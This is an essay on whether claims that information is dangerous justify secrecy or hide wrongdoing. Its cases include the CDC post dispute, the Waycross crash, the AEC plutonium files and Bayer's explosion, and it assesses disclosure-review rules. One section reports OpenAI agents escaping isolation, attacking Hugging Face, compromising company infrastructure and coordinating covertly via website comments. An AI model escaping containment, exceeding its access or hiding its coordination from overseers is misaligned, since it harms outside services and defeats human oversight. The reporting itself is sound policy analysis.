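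Manheim replied that he had never claimed an existential risk. He wanted LessWrong to have higher standards than other sites, and he distinguished between discussing an agency's failures and telling people who knew nothing about the virus to stop listening to the agency. He also said the post was full of factual errors and unreasonable criticisms. In particular, he objected that it blamed the CDC for restrictions on private testing that came from the Department of Health and Human Services and the Food and Drug Administration. The current version of the post names those two bodies.

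Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so if the post's claims were false, they weren't information hazards. People can deal with a false claim by correcting it, and Manheim had offered corrections. He complained that hardly anybody discussed them. Part of the reason may be that he had also asked for the post's removal, which was more exciting to argue about. He later said he regretted bringing up information hazards instead of concentrating on the post's errors.

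Another commenter turned the accusation back on Manheim, asking whether his own criticism might be an information hazard, since it could lead people to trust the CDC wrongly and die. The commenter also asked how many people he had consulted before posting it. Manheim answered that he had often discussed trust during pandemics with experts. Each side could accuse the other of endangering lives, but these accusations were not evidence of who was right about testing or masks.

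The best reply to Manheim came from one of the post's writers, who promised to withdraw any claim that turned out to be wrong but was less sure about withdrawing true claims that might have bad consequences. The writer allowed that trusting the CDC may have benefited people by leading them to get vaccinated and wash their hands, but asked how anyone could be confident that those things worked if people could suppress evidence against them. The case for suppressing criticism of an agency assumes that people should trust the agency, and suppression weakens the evidence for that assumption. This argument doesn't apply to a data hazard such as a pathogen's genetic sequence.

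As a compromise, somebody suggested showing the post only to logged-in users, so that it couldn't spread to readers with less context. Manheim said this would remove 95% of his concern, but LessWrong had no such feature at the time.

In June 2020 Manheim published a review of his own mistakes. He called his request to take the post down stupid, apologised for it, and said he had been wrong to defend the CDC's overall response. Elizabeth later reviewed *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*. She counted five claims about past events that nothing had overturned. She also assessed three guesses the CDC had made with too little information. She thought the guess about packages was right, the one about masks was wrong, and the third was too ambiguous to judge. She was reviewing her own post, and being right about masks doesn't show that the post did no harm. Nobody measured whether it changed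 what anyone did.

### Danger, orthodoxy and self-interest

Manheim gained nothing obvious from defending the CDC, whereas OpenAI had a business to protect. Joshi, in *The Censor's Burden*, quotes a definition of censorship by the philosopher J.P. Messina that covers both kinds of motive. Under this definition, censors try to suppress something because it is dangerous, because it threatens a moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or because it would harm their own material interests.

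A single act of suppression can have all of these motives. For example, an employee of an AI company might discover that its safeguards are easy to defeat, and her managers might forbid her to publish. Her finding would help attackers, but it would also contradict what everyone at the company says about its approach to safety, and customers might leave. The managers themselves may not know which reason mattered most to them. Even if an outsider confirms that the danger was real, that doesn't show it was why they stopped her from publishing.

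A better test is how the company treats an equally dangerous fact that makes it look good. If it advertises that its model is expert at breaking into computers but suppresses evidence that the model's safeguards fail, danger is probably not its only reason. The test is only a rough guide, because few pairs of facts are equally dangerous.

Messina's definition of censorship depends on intent, so two people can do the same thing and only one of them be a censor. In Joshi's example, a journal editor who rejects a paper because it is poor isn't censoring it. An editor who drops an article to please an advertiser probably is engaging in censorship.

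Joshi also argues that knowing a belief is true isn't enough to justify censoring challenges to it. If you know that you are meeting a friend at a certain restaurant, you can reasonably drive there, but you shouldn't switch off your phone, because the plan might change. Likewise, a censor might know enough to act on a belief but not enough to block all future evidence against it. Her justification also weakens over time, because the longer people have been unable to challenge the belief, the more she has to wonder what they have discovered and kept to themselves, or never bothered to look for.

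Joshi writes about people who suppress challenges to a belief, so his argument applies mainly to organisations that treat criticism as the hazard. A laboratory that withholds the details of an experiment can still find out that it was mistaken if it welcomes argument about the risks, but if it forbids that argument too, it stops hearing from people who could point out the mistake.

In *When to Suppress Speech*, Huemer (2022) rejects Mill's claim that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that she can't be wrong. He argues that to justify suppressing an idea, it is enough that doing so has a higher expected value than allowing it. But he adds that people who suppress opinions on controversial public questions are quite likely to be mistaken, because if people were generally reliable about such questions, they would agree on the answers.

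Huemer would let private organisations suppress lies about matters of fact and personal attacks on people who aren't public figures, but not wrongheaded opinions about public affairs. By that rule, LessWrong was right to leave the CDC post up, because Manheim accused the post's writers of errors and bad judgement, not of lying. Huemer also warns that suppression can discourage people from discussing related subjects that nobody meant to restrict. This seems especially likely with information hazards, because people often can't learn exactly what they are supposed to avoid.

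### How much suspicion is justified?

A claim of danger should make an outsider somewhat more suspicious, but how much more depends on how often honest organisations make such claims. Suppose one organisation in ten has something to hide. When challenged by critics, organisations with something to hide claim that the information is dangerous in 80% of disputes, while honest ones do so in 20%.

Suppose that ten of 100 disputes involve an organisation with something to hide, and that eight of those ten organisations claim disclosure would be dangerous. Of the 90 honest organisations, 18 make the same claim. Eight of the 26 claims then come from organisations with something to hide, so a critic who hears the claim should raise her estimate of the probability that the organisation has something to hide from 10% to about 31%.

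That is a large increase, but more than two-thirds of the organisations that claim danger are still honest. A critic who took the claim as proof of dishonesty would usually be wrong, but she would have good reason to check. Suppose she asks the organisation to show the evidence to an independent expert, and that organisations with something to hide refuse 75% of the time and honest ones 25% of the time. A refusal would raise her estimate of the chance that the organisation is hiding something to 57%. Agreement would lower it to 13%, not far above her estimate before the organisation claimed danger.

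The result also depends on how often honest organisations plead danger, which varies by field. If they do so in 5% of disputes, the plea raises the probability from 10% to 64%, but if they do so in 60%, it raises it only to 13%. The higher rate might occur in a field with many real hazards, such as research on dangerous viruses, or in a community that rewards people for claiming hazards, as the 2023 essay describes. Honest people who claim too many hazards therefore make dishonest claims harder to detect.

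Even these figures overstate the number of pretexts, because an organisation can have something to hide and also hold information that really is dangerous. Some of the eight suspicious pleas might therefore be true, and publishing everything to expose the organisation could still get people hurt.

### The defence of secrecy

People can abuse almost any rule that protects something valuable. Hospitals can invoke patients' privacy to conceal bad treatment, and companies can use legal confidentiality to hide fraud, but few people conclude that medical records should be public. The possibility of abuse is a reason to supervise a rule, but it is a reason to abolish the rule only if abuse is so common, or so hard to prevent, that people would be better off without the protection. The 2023 essay doesn't show this for information hazards, because it doesn't estimate how many claims were false or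 how much harm the true ones prevented.

Critics may also have ulterior motives. A competitor may demand openness because it wants the method, and a commentator may attract more readers by accusing a laboratory of lying than by admitting that she can't tell. Someone who wants dangerous details can insist that the danger is imaginary to provoke an expert into revealing them. The expert must then either reveal them or look foolish to protect the public. If everyone treats an unproven danger as a bluff, experts who responsibly withhold details will lose arguments that careless experts would win by revealing them.

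Demanding complete proof can therefore do as much harm as blind trust. The essay's requirement of strong empirical evidence works best if somebody can inspect the evidence privately, and a later section considers how to arrange that. Otherwise, an honest researcher could satisfy her critics only by showing them the information she thinks should be withheld from everyone.

Some organisations have defended much stricter secrecy. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. It feared that its work might help others build more powerful AI. It also believed that its researchers were avoiding promising ideas for fear of where they might lead, and would think more freely if publication were not the default. In 2022 the AI company Conjecture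 published a policy that classed projects as secret, private or public, with different rules about who could know of each.

A standing rule like MIRI's has an advantage over a claim of danger made in the middle of an argument. The organisation adopts the rule before it knows which results will be embarrassing, so it can't have invented the rule to silence a particular critic. An organisation that withholds nearly everything does so whether or not it has something to hide, so by the calculation above, its silence in any one dispute is no evidence either way.

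But a general rule can hide a bad result as easily as a dangerous one, and outsiders lose even the weak clue they would get from a claim that a particular result was dangerous. The rule can also deprive the organisation's own staff of criticism. The essay describes colleagues who couldn't tell one another what they were working on, so they couldn't ask for help or learn that somebody had already tried the same thing. MIRI's rule might free researchers to have bold ideas, but fewer people would be able to tell them when those ideas were wrong.

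## When has secrecy justified by danger hidden wrongdoing or error?

While a secret lasts, outsiders can rarely prove that the danger cited to justify it was a pretext. They have a better chance decades later, or when a legislature investigates, because they can then compare officials' claims with the files. Three American cases have left enough records for this comparison: an Air Force crash report, a series of medical experiments and an explosion at a chemical plant. The organisations involved had legitimate secrets as well as embarrassing ones, so the cases are less clear-cut than they first appear.

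### The crash at Waycross

On 6 October 1948, an engine of a B-29 bomber caught fire during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, and nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

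The Air Force refused, and its Secretary told the trial judge that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The Air Force's senior lawyer swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the survivors about anything that wasn't classified. The judge ordered the government to show him the documents so he could check the claim. When it refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as proven and awarded damages.

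The Supreme Court overturned the award. The justices recognized that too much questioning by a judge may expose the secret, but that asking nothing invites "intolerable abuses". Under their compromise, the head of the department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim, and the judge must decide from the circumstances whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If there is, the judge shouldn't insist on reading the document, even in private. A judge should examine the claim more closely when the other side badly needs the document, but no need can override a real military secret.

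The justices thought the widows' need for the report was weak, because they could have questioned the survivors. They also observed that nothing linked the electronic equipment to the accident, so the widows should have been able to prove the cause without touching on secrets. By the same reasoning, the Air Force should have been able to explain the crash without describing the equipment, but no judge had read the report to see whether it did. The widows settled for 75% of the original award.

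Early in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned on the internet that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records, and she ordered the ones on her father's crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which campaigns for access to government records, the records mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details and otherwise described negligence. The investigators had blamed errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew.

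The families went back to court and accused the Air Force of fraud. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, government lawyers replied that details that look trivial today may have been sensitive half a century ago. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the families' claim in *Herring v. United States* (2005). Because the families were in effect alleging perjury, the judges asked only whether the Air Force's sworn statements could reasonably be read as true.

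Much of the answer depended on the word "its" in the Secretary's objection to revealing the plane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". The families thought it referred to the electronic equipment. The judges thought it more naturally meant the airplane, in which case the Air Force had claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29, which the report did discuss. The widows' own lawyers had read the word that way in the 1950s. In a footnote, the judges added that the report named the squadron running the project and revealed that the project needed a bomber able to fly at 20,000 feet or more. They thought it nearly impossible to know now what would have interested a Soviet spy.

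This cleared the Air Force of fraud, but the judges said they did not need to decide whether the report had been dangerous. They read the Air Force's claim so broadly that it would cover almost any explanation of why a bomber crashed. The Air Force could perhaps have blacked out the squadron and the altitude and given the widows the rest. Its officials may have sincerely believed that everything about a B-29 should stay secret, but the secrecy also kept evidence of the Air Force's own negligence from the people suing over it.

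### The Atomic Energy Commission's "dangerous" document

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the American nuclear programme on 1 January 1947. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, AEC officials said publicly that secrecy should be limited to the needs of national security, but privately also used it to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits.

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to the AEC's office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, telling it not to release any document on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In the full text, which a blog reposted as *U.S. AEC document* (2012), he also ordered staff to reclassify three papers from "restricted" to "secret" and check whether other agencies had received copies. He exempted papers on treating disease and did not mention weapons or foreign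 enemies.

The plutonium injections show that officials were worried about danger to the AEC and the doctors. During the wartime bomb project, doctors had injected patients with plutonium to study how the body absorbs and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, formerly the project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing that the secrecy rules protected. Two months later a declassification officer overruled him. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the advisory committee's report, quotes the officer's reasons. The document seemed "the most dangerous" because it described experiments on people in a "coldly scientific manner", and the government might face a "devastating lawsuit".

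In July, the directors of two divisions at Argonne National Laboratory also thought that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused, on the ground that the doctors had not given the material as treatment.

Meanwhile the AEC had adopted strict rules for future experiments. Carroll Wilson, its general manager, required a reasonable hope that the patient would benefit and, by November 1947, the patient's informed consent in writing. He also allowed old experiments to be declassified only if they had met these conditions. None of the 17 plutonium injections had, so they all stayed secret. An ethical rule thus became a reason to hide the experiments that most needed outside scrutiny. The results helped set safety procedures for handling plutonium, but the public couldn't get the main report until 1971.

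The AEC also had its insurance and public-relations staff review medical papers before release. In 1948, according to notes by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the insurance branch warned that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, a concern unrelated to military secrets.

The report *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986) described 31 experiments that had exposed about 695 people to radiation. The subject got much more attention when news stories appeared in late 1993. President Clinton created the advisory committee in January 1994, and the Department of Energy declassified Haywood's memo the next month. For decades until then, officials had maintained that such secrecy served only national security, according to the Deseret News article *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

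Some people answered that the experiments had never been very secret, because researchers had published many of them in medical journals at the time and even the popular press had covered them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments partly agreed, finding that after about 1950 the government had rarely classified research on human subjects. This is a better defence of the programme as a whole than of the decision to hide the injections.

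A possible defence, found in the committee's notes, is that officials thought bad publicity itself threatened national security, presumably because it could turn the public against the nuclear programme. An official could have sincerely believed this in 1947. But anyone who accepts the argument can classify every embarrassing fact about an important programme without lying about why.

The committee also thought that some of the secrecy was merited, and it couldn't always establish the motive. In the early 1950s officials concealed a programme that collected human tissue to study radioactive fallout, and people who gathered the bones of stillborn infants used a cover story. The committee found clear discussion of public relations in the files but had trouble finding a security reason for the secrecy. Surviving participants also struggled to reconstruct one when the committee asked them in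 1995.

### Bayer's 2,000 pages

On 28 August 2008 an explosion at Bayer CropScience's chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers and hurled a two-and-a-half-ton steel vessel across the site. The vessel missed a tank, about 80 feet from the blast, that could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Bayer was the only company in the United States still storing large quantities of MIC, and some of its neighbours wanted it to stop.

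The US Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, planned a public meeting on 19 March 2009 about the explosion. Bayer objected that public discussion could reveal "sensitive security information" protected by a 2002 law on maritime security, which applied because the plant was on a waterfront. The Board cancelled the meeting while it considered the claim, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident* (2009). The claim had some basis, since a terrorist might well want to know how a company stores a chemical like MIC.

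Some of Bayer's managers had hoped to use the law to keep information about MIC from the Board itself. They then learned that the Board's staff were entitled to see it, according to *Bayer v CSB Hearing* (2009), on a blog about chemical-plant security. So Bayer labelled about 2,000 pages as sensitive, which restricted what the Board could tell the public. Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee that was investigating, quoted the company's lawyers in his *Opening Statement* (2009). Their instructions were to be "liberal" with the label and to strike out references to any equipment, piping or document involving MIC or chlorine.

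Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, admitted the motive in written testimony that April. Members of Congress read parts of it aloud at the hearing, as recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript, *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009). Buckner wrote that Bayer had wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid pressure to store less MIC. He conceded that it had sought secrecy partly "to prevent the public debate from occurring in the first place". Organisations seldom admit this during a dispute, but Buckner may have had little choice, because the committee had already reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents.

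By then Bayer had sent the 2,000 pages to outside lawyers, who kept the label on only about 240 of them (12%). The Coast Guard, which enforced the rules, had not checked whether those pages deserved it. But it did review the slides for the Board's rescheduled meeting, and it asked the Board to leave out only the time of day when workers moved MIC within the plant. An attacker could use that detail, and neighbours did not need it to understand the accident.

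The dispute also used up much of the Board's time. Its chairman, John Bresland, told the subcommittee that it had "just about killed us". He had a staff of 37, and the team assigned to Bayer had basically put on hold its investigation of a deadly explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia. Bresland feared that other companies would use the same tactic to delay investigations for years.

In the *Statement of William B. Buckner, President and CEO of Bayer Cropscience* (2009), Buckner maintained that the company had not withheld any information from the Board. This is consistent with the other facts, because the labels restricted what the Board could publish, not what it could read. He also asked for clearer guidance on how the security rules applied to accident investigations. Greg Walden, a subcommittee member who criticised Bayer severely, agreed that the rules were unclear and that plants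 do have information terrorists shouldn't see. The rules also encouraged companies to label too much, because they penalised disclosing protected information but not overusing the label, as a Coast Guard admiral confirmed at the hearing.

Bayer also had a safety argument for keeping its large store of MIC. The plant's manager said that without it, the company would have to build four separate production units. These would start up and shut down more often, and start-ups are the most dangerous part of the process. He may have been right, but the way to find out was to debate it in public, which Bayer had been trying to prevent.

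Bayer had also kept quiet on the night of the explosion. When an emergency dispatcher asked whether the explosion was in a unit containing toxic chemicals, the company's representative replied, "I'm only allowed to tell you that we have an emergency in the plant." Local officials told about 40,000 residents to stay indoors without knowing what was in the smoke. Buckner said the company had passed on all relevant information, but the committee's staff and Bresland said that recordings of the calls supported the local officials. This silence may have endangered more people than the labels did, but Bayer did not claim that the facts were too dangerous to share.

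### When the secret was real

The government had a much better case for secrecy in 1979, when it tried to stop the *Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. A federal judge barred publication that March. The government dropped its lawsuit in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the magazine then published the article.

A restriction can fail even when the subject is a real weapon, so its failure doesn't prove that officials were bluffing. The *Progressive*'s writer had no access to classified documents, so others could do the same. The Air Force and the AEC had weaker grounds for secrecy, but they kept their files closed for decades because nobody could work out from first principles what a mechanic had done wrong in 1948 or what a doctor had injected into a patient. An organisation's records of its own mistakes are much easier to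 keep secret than a scientific idea.

### OpenAI's escaped agents

In 2026, researchers accused OpenAI of withholding information about *AI agents*, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about...* reported in September that more than 1,000 of the company's agents had escaped from environments meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI disclosed that attack and let two outside organisations investigate it, on terms discussed in the next section.

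Another group of researchers then found what was probably a separate set of OpenAI agents, which had been getting onto the open internet since May. These agents used comments on a German website as a message board to work together. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to have known about this and never disclosed it. Other investigators have since found more incidents that they suspect involved OpenAI's agents.

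OpenAI did not respond when NPR asked about the German website, so readers have only the researchers' inference about what the company knew. It has been more open about Hugging Face. It published its own report, announced that it was improving how it monitors and contains agents, and said it had encrypted and stored away the internal model involved. But it gave few details about how agents had also compromised part of its own infrastructure, and it didn't bring in outside investigators for that compromise.

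NPR's account contains no sign that OpenAI cited danger to justify its silence about the website. The company didn't mention the incident. People may have good reason to criticise that, as they did when Bayer's representative refused to answer the dispatcher, but it is not an abuse of the idea of an information hazard. OpenAI may not have broken a reporting rule either. California requires companies to report "critical" AI incidents, but according to NPR, OpenAI's incidents fall below the law's threshold.

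Silence can be harder to challenge than a claim of danger. When an organisation says a document is too dangerous to release, critics at least know it exists and can ask for someone independent to read it. Nobody could ask OpenAI for its records on the German website until outsiders discovered what the agents were doing there.

If OpenAI had cited danger as its reason for secrecy, it might have been partly right. The agents in the Hugging Face investigation had exploited at least one previously unknown software flaw, and it would have been reasonable to withhold the details until someone had repaired it. The company could still have announced that agents had reached the internet, and when, without explaining how. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a firm that works on securing advanced AI, wanted developers to answer questions such as whether their agents had ever broken into outside services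 or tried to undermine their own safety training. A company could answer yes or no to these without revealing a technique.

### Exposed abuses are not a sample

These cases prove that people have used secrecy to hide negligence, unethical experiments and an unwelcome debate. They can't show how often this happens, because the public learns about abuses and justified secrets at different rates.

Suppose organisations make 1,000 claims of danger, of which 100 are pretexts and 900 are honest. If 20 of the pretexts and nine of the honest claims eventually become public, 69% of the 29 known cases will be abuses, although the true rate is 10%. The public could see the same 29 cases if 500 of the claims were pretexts and the organisations hid them better. So nobody can work out from the exposed cases alone how often claims of danger are pretexts.

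Justified secrets are especially likely to be missing from the record. If withholding a document prevents an attack, nothing visible happens and nobody has a reason to investigate. Nobody will publish an account of a secret that is still dangerous, so the justified secrets people hear about tend to be temporary. Midnight Blue's work on police radios and Microsoft's on DNA screening, for example, came out once others had had time to respond.

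Many abuses must be missing too. Bayer's lawyers and Haywood wrote their instructions down, and a more careful organisation would have given them orally. Loether found the crash report only because the Air Force had kept and later declassified it. A presidential committee and a congressional investigation, both with access to internal files, uncovered the other two cases. A private company that never faces such an inquiry may never have to disclose its files.

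Hindsight also makes it easy to call the secrecy absurd, because a reader now knows that the B-29 is obsolete and that its crew made mistakes. Officials at the time had to guess what the Soviet Union already knew. The judges in 2005 couldn't reconstruct that guess, and neither can a historian who has only the accident report.

These abuses may plausibly have happened because nobody independent read the documents in time. Most of Bayer's labels were removed once outside lawyers looked at them. But honest organisations also keep documents that no outsider reads, so showing that independent review prevents abuse would require comparing organisations that have it with similar ones that don't.

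To estimate how often claims of danger are pretexts, someone would have to choose claims at random and read the material withheld in each case. The review of Bayer's pages came closest, because the lawyers examined every page the company had labelled, not just those that drew complaints. They removed the label from 88% of the pages. That figure comes from a single company whose lawyers had told it to label liberally, so it is a poor guide to the rate at a virus laboratory or an AI developer.

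## What rules keep a justified restriction from becoming a pretext?

Outside lawyers removed the secrecy label from most of Bayer's pages, but only months after the explosion. A rule could require an outside review as soon as an organisation withholds something as dangerous, and require someone to sign for the result. Keivan Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, proposed such a rule for AI safety research in July 2026, as part of the code in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*.

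### Navaie's procedure

Researchers begin by choosing one of four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain |
| L1, public with redactions | Public material with sensitive prompts, model weights or details of attacks removed, and a recorded reason for the cuts |
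| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who will try to repeat or break the result |
| L3, delayed release | For now, the fact that something is withheld and why; the material itself once the risk has fallen or a defence exists |

L2 concerns who sees the material and L3 concerns when, so these levels don't form a single scale from open to secret. A team could use both for one file, showing it to vetted people now and to everybody in two years.

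Researchers who want to publish less than L0 requires must put their case to a committee. It has at least three members: the study's principal investigator, a safety reviewer who took no part in the study, and an expert from outside. They complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
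3. whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would reduce the danger;
4. which level of disclosure applies;
5. a date or event after which the committee will consider releasing more.

A part left blank is a reason to refuse the restriction. Whoever wants to withhold information must justify doing so, as under the NSABB's rule for the bird flu papers.

The committee then records in a public log the level, the kinds of material withheld, the basic reason, the review date and the names of the members who signed. Outsiders still can't see the material, but they know that it exists, whom to hold responsible and when to ask again.

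People who disagree with a restriction can appeal through a public channel for corrections. They can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

Navaie asks for stricter review when more depends on the research. If a company relies on a study to justify releasing a model, the decision goes to a standing body like the boards that approve experiments on people. The body keeps minutes, and its chair signs a statement that the members completed the form in good faith.

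### How an organisation could get round it

A company could follow most of these rules and still hide an embarrassing result. Navaie doesn't say who appoints the committee, and the principal investigator, whose reputation may depend on the study, sits on it. The safety reviewer must be independent of the study but could work for the same company. Where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, the company's own safety team may replace the outside expert. The company must still name an external reviewer for any claim that a method makes AI safer or any claim that supports releasing a model. For other research, three employees could make the whole decision.

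The appeal has the same gap, because two of the original members, possibly including the principal investigator, could sit on the new committee of four. The review date also offers limited protection. If the committee ignores it, the restriction stays in place until somebody complains.

The form leaves out half the comparison that Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. It has questions about harm, but none about what the public would gain from the material or whether attackers could get it elsewhere. A committee that answered every question carefully might therefore withhold too much.

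It also doesn't allow commercial reasons for withholding information, although Navaie designed the four levels to protect trade secrets as well as public safety. To satisfy the committee, a company that wanted to protect a valuable training method would have to call it dangerous. That would encourage companies to mix commercial and safety motives, which already makes claims of danger hard to judge.

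Navaie expects members to take more care because their names are public. They may, but mostly to avoid approving something harmful. If they approve a publication and somebody gets hurt, everyone will know whom to blame, but hardly anyone will find out if they withhold something harmless.

Some of the proposed defences against box-ticking are better. Auditors would check randomly chosen papers, and a lottery would decide which important safety claims an independent team had to test, so a company couldn't steer checkers away from its weakest work. Authors would also publish a *hash* of each key file, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. An organisation could do the same for a file it withholds. Attackers could learn practically nothing from the hash, but an investigator who obtained the file years later could use it to confirm that nobody had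 altered the file.

Nobody has tested whether the procedure reduces misuse. Navaie did test another part of the same code, a scoring scheme for research papers. Two people who marked three papers agreed on 83% of the marks, which suggests that reviewers can apply the scheme, but the test did not examine what a committee would do with a result that embarrassed its employer. Navaie says the code is not "a validated intervention" and wants a journal, funder or laboratory to adopt it in a trial.

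That trial may be hard to arrange, because an organisation that adopted the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Navaie proposes that conferences, funders and regulators require the code. Conferences can reject a paper, but companies publish their model reports without needing anyone's approval, so only a regulator or an important customer could require them to follow the procedure for those reports.

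### How much a passed check should reassure

The value of an outside check depends heavily on who does the checking. In the earlier invented calculation, organisations made 26 claims of danger, 18 honest and eight pretexts, so a critic who heard such a claim put the chance of a pretext at 31%. Suppose an outside reviewer now reads the withheld material in every case and passes 90% of honest claims and 10% of pretexts.

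On average, 17 claims pass, of which 16.2 are honest and 0.8 are pretexts, so a pass lowers the chance that a claim is a pretext from 31% to about 5%. Nine claims fail, of which 7.2 are pretexts, so a failure raises that chance to 80%. A failure isn't proof of a pretext, because the reviewer wrongly rejects an average of 1.8 honest claims.

When a reviewer approves a restriction, the odds that it is a pretext are multiplied by her pass rate for pretexts divided by her pass rate for honest claims. If she passes 10% of pretexts and 90% of honest claims, her approval cuts those odds to one-ninth. If she approves everything, the odds don't change, so her approval is worthless however distinguished she is. Most real reviewers fall somewhere between these two, and critics can't be sure where.

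| The reviewer | Chance of a pretext after a pass |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Has a one-in-five chance of approving whatever the organisation wants | 12% |
| Has an even chance of doing so | 20% |
| Certain to do so | 31% |
| Independent, but the organisation may try three reviewers and mention only one who approves | 11% |

A fairly small doubt about the reviewer's independence more than doubles the remaining doubt about the claim. In the last row, a pretext has a 27% chance of getting past at least one of three honest reviewers, so an organisation can gain a good deal by approaching several reviewers. It therefore matters who picks the committee. An organisation should have to name its reviewer before the review begins and publish the outcome whatever it is.

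A second reviewer helps only if she reaches her own view. If two independent reviewers both pass a claim, the chance that it is a pretext falls from 5% to about 0.5%, but if the second trusts the first, the chance stays at 5%.

The reviewer also has to judge whether each passage needs to be withheld. The Air Force's report on the Waycross crash mentioned secret equipment, so a reviewer asked only whether it contained anything secret might have approved withholding the whole document, including the mechanics' mistakes. STREAM's attestation rule requires only that the outside party's statement be "relevant" to what is missing, which leaves open whether the reviewer must check each passage.

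### The American ban on hiding embarrassment

The US government has had a rule against using classification as a pretext for more than 40 years. The current version is section 1.7 of *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to protect anyone from embarrassment, to hold back competitors, or to delay the release of something that doesn't need protection. An order of April 1982 banned classification for the same purposes in almost the same words. The 2009 version adds that officials may not keep information classified for these purposes either.

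Colonel Haywood's 1947 instruction to hide documents that might lead to lawsuits would clearly break this rule. The crash report is a harder case because the ban depends on the official's purpose. An official who kept the report secret to protect both the equipment and the Air Force could cite the permitted reason, and the order has no rule for mixed motives.

Other rules in the 2009 order make officials more accountable. Whoever first classifies a document must normally put their name or an identifier on it, give a reason, and mark which portions are secret. They must also set a date or event for release, usually within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions such as the identities of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. The information is then supposed to become public automatically unless somebody acts to keep it secret. This is better than Navaie's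 procedure, under which information stays secret until somebody acts to release it.

People with authorised access who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Their agency must protect them from retribution and offer review by an impartial official or panel. They can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which also hears appeals from members of the public who have asked an agency to declassify a document. The title of ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* refers to this panel.

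Unlike judges, however, its members all work for the executive branch, whose secrets they review. They are senior officials from the National Archives, the Departments of Defense, Justice and State, and the offices of the president's national security adviser and intelligence director. If an agency loses, its head can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime. The order also tells officials not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need, but it expressly bars anyone from enforcing that instruction in court.

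As written, the order also corrects the incentive that encouraged Bayer to label too much. An official who knowingly or negligently breaks the rules by classifying something faces the same range of penalties as one who leaks a secret, from a reprimand to dismissal.

#### Whether the ban works

The order is still in use, as ISOO's *Appeal Procedures for the ISCAP* (2026) confirms, but observers inside and outside the government agree that officials classify too much. The *CY2025 Report to Congress* from the Public Interest Declassification Board, a government advisory body, calls this a "longstanding problem". Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) calls overclassification rampant under both parties and points out that agencies often disagree about the same document. For example, the State Department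 may approve a release, only for the CIA to overrule it.

Appeals are slow. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that in 400 of 1,336 pending declassification appeals, some dating from 2011, the panel was still waiting for agencies to send it the records. An agency can therefore delay the review of its own secrecy by not sending them. LLRX recommends requiring agencies to treat the panel's decisions as precedents, so that people who appeal don't have to win the same argument again for each document.

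None of this shows that section 1.7 has failed. Officials may classify too much out of caution, which the ban on hiding embarrassment doesn't address, and they might have hidden more without it. The figures that could help settle the question don't exist. According to Harper, ISOO last reported government-wide totals for 2017, when officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million *derivative* ones, in which someone reuses or summarises information that is already secret. ISOO stopped because the agencies' data were so poor. The 2017 totals amount to more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, so a single bad original decision can be repeated many times.

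Harper wants Congress to define "damage to the national security" more strictly, fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and pay rewards to staff who successfully challenge a classification. The rewards would give people who can already read a document a reason to object to its classification. Nearly 30 years ago, a commission on government secrecy urged Congress to legislate, and Congress largely ignored it.

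### California's rules for AI companies

The California law SB 53 applies some of the same ideas to AI companies. It completed its passage on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved.

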